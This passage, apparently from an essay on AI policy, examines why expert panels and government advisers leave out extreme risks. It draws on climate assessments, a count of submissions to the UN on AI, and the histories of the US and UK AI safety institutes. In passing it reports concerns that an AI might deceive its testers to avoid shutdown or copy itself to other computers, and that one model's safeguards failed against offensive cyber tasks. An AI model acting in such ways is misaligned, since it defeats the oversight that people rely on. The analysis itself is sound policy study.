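When a group needs every member's signature, members who will resign over a passage can get it removed despite objections from members who want to keep it but won't resign. Metzinger could have threatened to resign if the passage was removed, but he stayed. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the result as a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

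### Why consensus panels leave out extremes

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in climate science. In *Assessing Extreme Outcomes* (1997), the working paper behind the journal article *Extreme outcomes* (1999), Patt asked why many reviews of climate change did not mention that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, which could raise the sea by five metres or more. Most evidence suggested the ice was stable, and one expert put the chance of a rapid collapse in the next century or two at about 0.1%. But scientists kept publishing on the question in leading journals, so the reviewers were very unlikely to have missed it.

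Patt's explanation starts with how badly people handle very small probabilities. They tend either to round them down to nothing or to treat them as a serious prospect, and the way somebody presents the risk can tip them in either direction. What a reviewer does about this depends on the purpose of the review:

- A panel seeking agreement among experts from many countries and interests will avoid the subject. Its members would quarrel over how to present a collapse, and one alarming passage could bring controversy on the whole report.
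- An adviser whom a client pays for an answer will explain the risk in full if it bears on the client's question, and otherwise ignore it.
- An advocate will mention it briefly, either to alarm readers or to make the other side look foolish.

To test this, Patt classified 38 reviews published between 1981 and 1997 by purpose and by how they treated the ice sheet. His list gives these totals:

| Purpose of the review | No mention of collapse | Limited mention | Detailed and balanced account |
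|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Advice to a client | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Advocacy | 2 | 5 | 0 |

After Patt allowed for each review's length and publication year, consensus panels were still the least likely to mention a collapse.

The reviews written for clients covered the collapse most fully, which counts against the view that serving a client's decision makes advisers less candid about extremes. But five of the nine detailed reviews had "sea level" in their titles, so the clients had asked about something that a collapse would affect. The minister, by contrast, has asked about reporting break-ins. Patt's theory predicts that if he asked how AI could go most badly wrong, a paid adviser would explain loss of control in full, and a large panel might not. A US National Research Council panel left out the collapse in 1987, even though its report was about how to respond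 to changes in sea level.

Weaker evidence explains some of the omissions. Before 1987, all three consensus reviews and seven of the eight client reviews discussed the collapse. From 1987 onwards, two of the 11 consensus reviews and five of the nine client reviews did. Scientists had meanwhile grown more doubtful about a rapid collapse, which would lead any reviewer to give it less space. This less easily explains why the consensus panels dropped it so much more often, though with so few reviews, chance may have contributed.

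Patt's study has other weaknesses. Patt classified the reviews alone, looked at a single risk, and inferred the reviewers' motives without asking them. Patt concedes that other theories could explain the results. The study also covers only published reports, and some panel members may have warned officials in private.

Patt suggests that panels explain which subjects they have left out and direct readers to fuller treatments. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments, so their authors do not have to pretend to agree. Under a similar rule, Metzinger's side could have made its case in its own words without the consent of Dignum and Floridi.

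Readers can underestimate the probability of an extreme outcome even when a panel includes it. The IPCC uses a fixed set of terms for probability. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports an experiment with science undergraduates which suggested that ordinary readers use these terms differently from the IPCC, and may therefore underestimate the chance of the most severe outcomes.

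### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may also understate a danger on which they largely agree. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama". They collected earlier studies comparing the IPCC's projections with what later happened, and between 2008 and 2011 they interviewed scientists working on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

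The clearest error they found was in projections of sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The temperature projections were more accurate. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than followed, and its next three were roughly right. Overall, the IPCC underestimated more often than it exaggerated.

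Brysse and colleagues attribute the habit to the value scientists place on restraint, and think outside attacks reinforce it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". But outside pressure can't be the whole explanation. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry or political party had a stake in the question.

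In one of the interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were more pessimistic than those in its report. In another, Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC reports, said that each report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. If Shanklin is right, the scientists held back something they believed, and neither disagreement nor weak evidence would excuse that. However, he was describing other people's views, and he did not say how many people held them.

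The IPCC's 2007 report is a harder case to judge. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than computer models had predicted, so the IPCC did not trust the models. It could have published rough estimates from simpler methods or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Instead, it assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate, said so in the report, and projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but find it equally plausible that the IPCC was too cautious.

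RealClimate (2019), a site on climate science, rejects the idea that scientists avoid drama and argues that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, the IPCC left out faster ice flow because it had no reliable number for it, and would also have left out a reassuring effect it couldn't calculate. Other scientists object to the broader claim that their field underestimated climate change. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, points out that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

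RealClimate's explanation may apply even better to AI than to climate. The minister's adviser can count break-ins and estimate the cost of a hospital outage, but her one-in-twenty estimate for a loss-of-control catastrophe rests on judgment. An organisation that publishes only what it can measure will leave that estimate out, even if nobody there is timid or wants to please the minister. Urging staff to be braver would achieve little, because the organisation would still have to let them publish judgments, labelled as such and with a range. The UN's scientific panel on AI partly did this in 2026, when it devoted a brief to loss of control but gave no probability.

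A panel that shared the adviser's view would find it harder to defend leaving the risk out altogether, because her estimate is fifty times the 0.1% that the expert gave for the ice sheet and covers a much shorter period.

### What 1,534 submissions to the UN left out

Organisations could make written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance on their own behalf, without needing 51 other experts to agree. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie reports that his team searched the 1,534 submissions for exact strings of letters and found "cyber" in about a third and "takeover" in one. He takes this as a sign that hardly anyone raises the largest risks, and that many of those who worry about them censor themselves.

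The search was a poor test of either claim, because "cyber" also matches words such as "cybersecurity", and "takeover" is only one of many ways to describe a loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, wrote about AI systems that their developers cannot reliably "predict, audit, or correct". A search for "takeover" would miss this passage, though it is plainly about loss of control. The African Union similarly warned that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down.

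One of Segerie's readers had an AI model search every submission for concern about loss of control or something similar, and it found 108 that expressed such concern. Segerie replied that losing control of AI need not mean the end of humanity. With another model's help, he reviewed 64 submissions that his own software had marked as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

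| What the count looked for | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The string "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Concern about loss of control, in any wording | 108 | 7% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| The word "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| The phrase "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| An explicitly existential danger, in any wording | about 9 | 0.6% |
| The word "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

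The recount finds a much smaller gap, with "cyber" appearing about five times as often as concern about loss of control, instead of 518 times as often as "takeover". Both AI models may have made mistakes, and neither count includes a check by human readers. Still, more than 90% of the submissions seem not to have raised loss of control, so Segerie is right that a UN official who read a random handful would probably learn little about it.

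His claim about self-censorship depends on how many of the organisations privately believe that AI could end humanity, which a word count cannot measure. If 10% believe it, about 153, and nine of them wrote so, then 94% kept quiet. If only 1% believe it, about 15, then 40% kept quiet. Most of the organisations may never have considered the question. The reader's count supports this, since fewer than 1% of the submissions brought up loss of control only to doubt it or to mention it neutrally. An organisation that works on data protection or schools is not hiding a belief when it writes about what it knows.

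Some authors may also avoid terms such as "AGI". Segerie cites Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who is sceptical of early regulation. After the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that people in global policy circles consider it impolite, even slightly discrediting, to talk about very powerful AI, because they see AGI as an American imperialist idea. An adviser who knows this might describe the danger in other words, which is framing, or leave it out. But the officials Ball met had heard of the idea and dismissed it, and some of the people who wrote to the UN probably had too.

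### A letter that named no risk

The best evidence that advice is tailored to the agenda is the joint submission that CeSIA declined to sign, which mentioned "unacceptable risks" without naming any. According to Segerie, the ten or so organisations behind it privately take catastrophic risk seriously, so disbelief doesn't explain the omission. Lack of evidence doesn't explain it either, because they left out even cyber-attacks, for which there was plenty of evidence.

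The drafters left out the risks for tactical reasons. They hoped the letter would gain them access and feared that naming a risk would prevent that. Segerie tried to persuade them to name the risks and failed. He doesn't identify the organisations, so nobody else can easily check his account of what they believed or ask whether the letter gained them any access.

The letter named no specific risks, so it is weaker evidence that advice leaves out larger risks in particular. It may also have misled its readers less than a more detailed letter would have. An official who reads "unacceptable risks" knows he has to ask which ones, whereas a list of cyber-attacks and fraud would have looked complete.

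Segerie has seen the same thing elsewhere. He says almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely to him about existential risk obscure the subject in public. His own organisation, CeSIA, took the page about risks off its website after somebody persuaded its staff that they would look more institutional without it. It also removed a detailed explanation of the risks from the FAQ for its red lines campaign. He now thinks both decisions were mistakes. The CeSIA examples are convincing because he is reporting his own conduct, and it reflects badly on him.

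Segerie's evidence is weaker when he infers self-censorship from what other people publish. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio announced an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Connor Leahy complained that it left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control completely, or even played them down. Segerie cites this as a case of people close to the problem censoring themselves. But many experts write that report together, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether Bengio held back, his co-authors disagreed with him, or they all thought they had nothing new to report. The drafts and the reviewers' comments might show which explanation is right, as the successive drafts did for the European guidelines.

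## Whether candid advisers lose their place in government

The organisations that named no risks in their joint letter were trying to protect their access. Whether advisers are right to worry about losing access depends on how governments treat people who tell them unwelcome things. Advisers who work for a government have the most to fear, because ministers can dismiss them, cut their budgets or change what they work on.

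In November 2023 the American and British governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI models. Both depended on AI companies to share their models voluntarily. Three years later, Britain's prime minister was reading his institute's warnings aloud to a parliamentary committee, while the American institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The American record only partly supports the conclusion that Britain rewards candour and the United States punishes it.

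### The American institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). He wanted CAISI to promote American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. This was a change of agenda of the kind new governments often make. Lutnick complained about regulation and did not mention the institute's test results.

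In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. While he was still completing the hiring formalities, it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

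Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, described this more harshly in an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that Burns had been "ousted just four days into his tenure" and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared it a supply-chain risk. No official has confirmed that this was why Burns lost the job, but the department can't have been punishing him for his findings as director, because he had no time to produce any.

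Fall left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), and a department official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department's spokesman had simply called Fall the next director and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

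### The order to stop publishing

Besides losing its directors, CAISI was told by Trump administration officials to pause public reports on the models it tested, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said that the pause would last while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed the week before, and that CAISI would probably go on testing models for other agencies.

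The executive order, whose text is public, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Officials worried at the time that criminals or hostile states might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

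This is a reasonable argument for secrecy. If CAISI reported that a certain model was good at breaking into hospital computers, criminals would learn which model to try. But the White House did not publicly give this reason. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the government's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's public reports on flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the reported order,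 the removal of Burns and Fall, and the disappearance of documents about CAISI's testing agreements with companies.

National security doesn't explain everything that Khanna describes. In late July, after the reported order, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So CAISI could still publish on cyberattacks, the most sensitive subject. Yet Khanna complained, citing press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those results would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Still, one joint assessment and one congressman's letter are not enough to establish what the policy was.

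The government has since renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two unnamed former officials who said the government had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could change the center's findings or make it say less, in deference to the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

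Some of these events are much better established than others:

| Event | What officials or documents confirm | What rests on unnamed sources or on critics |
|---|---|---|
| Burns loses the post, April 2026 | The Commerce Department chose Fall instead | The administration objected to his past at Anthropic |
| Publishing stops, June 2026 | The executive order set up classified testing | Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports |
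| Fall leaves, July 2026 | He resigned, and Raman became acting director | The White House forced him out |
| A new reporting line, November 2026 | Raman still doubles as acting director | CAISSI officials answer informally to the White House |

Nobody has reported that the White House altered a finding. But an informal reporting line makes this hard to check, because it may leave no record of what the White House asked for. Most politicisation of intelligence is thought to happen without a written order.

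### Relevance did not protect CAISI

CAISI's experience suggests that working on the government's priorities may not protect an adviser. The Trump administration gave CAISI its new name and mission. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models, and it did. A Republican senator praised the results, and OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI. Then Mythos made the security of AI models, CAISI's subject, urgent for the White House, and CAISI reportedly lost permission to publish.

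CAISI's relevance may even have contributed to this. When few people in government cared about testing AI models, the small centre at the Commerce Department could do it largely undisturbed. Once the results affected national security, more powerful agencies had reason to want control of them. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross.

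However, the administration could have closed CAISI in 2025 but kept it, probably because it found the work useful. CAISI seems to have continued testing models for other parts of government. Relevance may have helped it survive and keep some of its government readers, but did not preserve its freedom to publish.

We can't tell from CAISI's treatment what happens to a candid adviser. Neither Budd nor Khanna accuses the administration of suppressing a warning about loss of control, and the reports they wanted were mostly about security flaws and Chinese models. CAISI's treatment shows that depending on one government's goodwill can hurt an adviser who has said nothing controversial.

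### The British institute

Britain's institute also began with a politician's interest. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the AI Safety Institute that November and asked it to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

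The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, four months before the American renaming. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle 2025). The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department were handling.

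Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but it clearly had for anyone who had hoped it would study bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that nobody would now deal with a range of harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

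The AI Security Institute has continued to test for loss-of-control risks since the change. Kyle told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of whether models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves onto other computers.

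Both governments cut back what their institutes studied, but the British institute kept studying the larger risks because ministers counted them as security issues. This suits advisers who worry most about loss of control. Those who think biased software is the worst danger from AI would say, with some reason, that the government had silenced the institute on the most important subject. Neither government renamed its institute to punish candour, but advisers still lose their place when a minister drops their subject.

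Since then, the greatest threat to AISI's work has come from the companies. AISI has no legal power to make them share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. They also warn that it may lose access to unreleased models. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models, and noted that Anthropic had already declined once that month.

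AISI has a reason to avoid annoying any company that can withhold its next model, whatever the company's motive for withholding the current one. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised Anthropic's refusal with Andy Burnham in the House of Commons, which suggests that AISI has some protection, because a company that shuts out a respected institute may have to explain itself in public. But in November Burnham was still asking the companies to work with AISI.

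The institute was also slow to respond to Parliament. In a letter UK Parliament published on 7 September, the Commons business and trade committee reproached AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, because a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. The delay may have been an administrative muddle. But when an adviser is close to the prime minister and hard for a committee to reach, MPs are less able to check whether the adviser's public and private statements match.

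AISI's standing inside government rose that autumn. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had been AI adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer. On 23 September, Burnham's government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI's annual budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million.

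### The letter to the prime minister

The best evidence about candour in either country is the four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham on 29 November. It covers how fast AI is getting better at cyberattacks, how much companies now use AI to build their next models, and whether anyone can keep such systems under control.

The institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete without human help. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found this length doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The drop from eight months to under five raises yearly growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold.

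A prime minister dealing with an attack on his own work and pensions ministry could use those figures immediately. The directors also chose to warn him about loss of control. The minister's adviser would be doing much the same if she put her worry about loss of control in the same memo as the reporting rule.

Burnham did not punish them for it, and he asked the institute to publish the letter. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This was a considerable change, since Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham did not regard AI as a priority shortly before he took office.

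This is still an easy test for the directors. The passages Burnham read out do not criticise his policies, and recent incidents had already made him receptive. The letter also strengthened his case for an international agreement, because the warning came from his own experts. The directors would be more likely to lose their place if they told him in a year's time that his agreement was not working.

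We also can't tell how Trump would have treated American officials who sent him the same letter. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The difference between the two leaders may explain more of what happened to the institutes than anything their staff did.

### A drugs adviser who went public

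Both institutes are young, and neither has yet openly contradicted a policy its government was committed to. Some earlier advisers did. David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers on how strictly to control each drug. In 2008 the council recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the least serious legal category, but the government moved it up to class B. Early in 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and the government refused. Around the same time, Nutt published an article arguing that ecstasy was no more dangerous than horse riding. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him, but he kept his post.

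In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He also criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, told Nutt to resign. In a letter to The Guardian, Johnson wrote that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within a fortnight.

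Ministers had known for well over a year that the council disagreed with them about cannabis and had not dismissed anyone for it. Johnson acted after Nutt criticised the policy in public, so he was punishing the public criticism more than the findings. But findings and criticism are hard to separate. A scientist who says publicly that tobacco is more harmful than cannabis has in effect criticised a law that treats cannabis more severely, even if he never mentions the law. If AISI published evidence that no safeguard works on a model the government had just welcomed, ministers could call that campaigning too.

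Nutt kept an audience after he lost his access to government. He set up an independent committee of scientists, which published assessments of drugs. An adviser on loss of control of AI could do the same, but she would find it harder than a pharmacologist to continue her work outside government because she would no longer see unreleased models.

### The intelligence dismissals of 2025

The clearest case of officials losing their jobs after an unwelcome finding comes from American intelligence. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport people he said belonged to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He justified this by claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's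 activities in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed.

The government released the assessment in early May, after a press-freedom group requested it. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. According to emails reported by The New York Times, her acting chief of staff had earlier asked the analysts to rewrite their work so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The analysts did not change their main conclusion.

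The order of events suggests that the dismissals were punishment for a finding. The president had publicly committed himself to a claim, the analysts contradicted it, an official pressed them to revise their work, and the dismissals came soon after that work became public. This also matches Rovner's account of when leaders put pressure on intelligence agencies. Gabbard's office would say that it removed biased officials, and outsiders can't examine the evidence for that.

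A second dismissal that year is harder to interpret. In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. Trump had said that the strikes obliterated the main sites. The assessment leaked, and in August Hegseth dismissed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence but did not explain it. Hegseth also dismissed two senior naval officers who were not responsible for the assessment, so Kruse might have lost his post even without it.

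### Findings, associations or a change of agenda

Burns probably lost the CAISI post because of where he had worked. Excluding people for their past employers is a particular problem in AI, because few organisations build the most advanced models and many of the people who understand them best have worked for one of them. A government that refuses to appoint anyone from a company it dislikes will lose some of the best-qualified candidates. Those candidates can't protect themselves by choosing their words more carefully, since an old employer or a donor may still count against an adviser who holds back about loss of control to stay acceptable.

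A change of agenda is the most likely explanation for both renamings, and it may explain part of the order to stop publishing. Such a change gives an adviser little reason to be more or less candid, because if the next minister will reassign her whatever she says, staying silent about loss of control does little to protect her position.

Only the National Intelligence Council dismissals look mainly like punishment for a finding. Nutt's looks like punishment for public criticism. In both cases, the public knew that the advisers had contradicted a position the government had already committed itself to. The AISI letter was more alarming than anything Nutt or the analysts had written, but it did not embarrass Burnham. An adviser's job may therefore depend less on how frightening her warning is than on whether it shows her boss was wrong.

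The minister has made no public promise that loss of control is impossible, so his adviser can probably tell him in a private memo that she is worried about it without losing her place. The risk would be greater if he had just assured Parliament that AI was under control, and greater still if she contradicted him in a newspaper.

However, these are famous cases. A minister who is tired of an adviser's warnings can stop asking her to meetings instead of dismissing her, or appoint somebody less outspoken when her term ends, and nobody outside his office will know why. None of the people in these cases lost a post for warning about loss of control, but this doesn't show it never happens. ControlAI has kept its audience in Parliament while talking openly about extinction, but it is a campaign group, so no minister can dismiss it.

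## Whether rules can keep an adviser both independent and heard

An adviser whom ministers cannot dismiss has less reason to hold back findings they will dislike. Several scientific panels have rules meant to protect their members in this way while keeping governments interested. The panels usually describe this aim as giving advice that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". United Nations University (2025) similarly says that panels on AI should stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, but produce work that applies directly to governments' decisions. Directive 203 sets a similar requirement for American intelligence analysts.

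The formula rules out recommendations and very little else. A panel can follow it even if a government chooses its questions, edits its text, pays its staff or stops it from publishing. Whether a government has those four powers is a better guide to the panel's independence than whether the panel follows the formula.

### What governments get for approving the text

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives its member governments a large role at the beginning and end of its work. Experts draft each report's outline, and governments adjust and approve it. At one of these approval meetings, in Hangzhou, delegates sometimes argued over the wording late into the night, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. Scientists then write the chapters and take comments from governments and other experts. Finally, government representatives go through the Summary for Policymakers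 line by line until they all agree on it.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line (IPCC, 2024). After that, scientists can make only minor edits and changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary. Most of the science is therefore not negotiated, but most officials never read it. *The Politics of Approval* describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products, and the ones whose sentences end up in ministers' speeches.

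In return, the scientists get a result that governments feel bound by. De Pryck observes in *Governmental Approval* that the procedure makes member states feel they own the content. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence as the opinion of foreign academics if his own officials agreed to it.

However, governments can also take sentences out. According to Hai (2025), *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, when governments approved the IPCC's latest summary on cutting emissions, China suggested milder wording about phasing out fossil fuels, Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed, and the final text left it out. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. A spokesperson said it was only quoting the science. Fossil-fuel producers had helped to remove the phrase, and one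 of them then treated its absence as a scientific finding.

Hai also studied 574 statements from six IPCC summaries, using an NGO's record of which countries objected to the draft wording and which defended it. The main split was among large polluters, with long-industrialised countries such as the United States on one side and emerging economies such as India on the other. They argued less when the science was uncertain. Hai's explanation is that large polluters can all benefit from stressing the doubt. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

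If Hai is right, line-by-line approval would be especially risky for a report on loss of control, where the science is much less certain than it now is on climate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts America's share of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. The two governments disagree about much else, but they might agree to emphasise the uncertainty. The comparison with climate isn't exact, because a country's emissions do much of their damage elsewhere, while a country that lost control of an AI system might be the first to suffer. That would give its government a reason to leave the warning in, but only if it believed in the danger.

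### Neutral advice and useful advice

Advice written without government involvement may still not help governments. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that people expect a scientific committee to stay neutral about moral and political values while also helping a government reach its goals. She sees these expectations as incompatible, because doing more of one limits how much the committee can do of the other.

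Suppose a minister asks a committee whether there is enough evidence that people could lose control of AI. The answer depends on what the evidence is meant to justify. Weak evidence might justify requiring companies to report incidents, because that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Closing data centres would need much stronger evidence. Scientists can't say whether the evidence is sufficient without making a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. They could avoid that judgment by weakening each statement until nobody could dispute it, but their advice would then be too vague to help the minister decide.

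Pamuk doubts that a committee can solve this problem alone, so she wants outsiders to be able to see and challenge its judgments. She proposes that members who lose an argument publish a dissent explaining what they would have concluded and why, as judges on the US Supreme Court do.

One objection to publishing dissents is that politicians would pick whichever opinion suited them. Pamuk can't rule this out, since few committees do so. But she thinks the objection relies on too cynical a view of politicians and too much faith in scientists, whose unanimous advice on swine flu in 1976 was wrong. She also cites research in which people did not lose trust in scientific findings when scientists reported their uncertainty, especially when they gave it as a number. This should encourage the minister's adviser to report the one-in-twenty estimate with its range.

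Pamuk's best example of scrutiny comes from the American committee that advised on who should get COVID-19 vaccines first. It provisionally put essential workers ahead of older people, partly because more essential workers belonged to ethnic minorities, and called the difference in expected deaths "minimal". The committee met in public, so critics could point out that the difference was thousands of lives. The committee then gave people over 75 higher priority. In Britain, scientists dissatisfied with SAGE, the official advisory committee, formed a rival group called Independent SAGE and streamed some of its meetings online. Pamuk credits the group with pushing SAGE to publish more of its evidence.

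Both examples depended on outsiders having evidence to examine. The vaccine committee's critics could use the government's data on deaths, but much of the best evidence about an unreleased AI model belongs to the company that built it.

### Two reports instead of one

Hadrien Pouget, who writes on AI policy, argues in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". If he is right, an independent panel could be entirely candid about the risk of losing control of AI and still have no effect.

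Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed two separate reports in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, which followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Governments and scientists would together write a broad report on AI's benefits and risks every few years under UN auspices, much as the IPCC does. Another organisation would publish a narrower report on the most advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the narrower report's text, and governments might do no more than endorse its list of questions.

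The two reports would make up for each other's weaknesses. The IPCC's process typically takes five to seven years, and a report on AI that took as long would describe systems no longer in use. The academics could work faster and discuss forecasts that governments would be tempted to water down. The UN could formally request their report and use it in its own, which would bring it to governments that might otherwise ignore it. But Pouget and colleagues warned against tying the two closely, since a dispute at the UN could then delay the academics or pressure them to change their findings.

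They also found no ideal organisation to host the academics. The network of national AI safety institutes had the expertise but included too few countries. The OECD had produced similar reports for years but was unlikely to admit China as an equal. The International Science Council was more independent of governments, but its funding was unreliable.

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested combining both functions in one body, with a council of 40 governments and a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The UN General Assembly instead created a panel of 40 experts with no council of governments. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran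 and that richer countries fiercely opposed this.

As a result, there are now two international reports on AI that scientists control and none that governments approve line by line:

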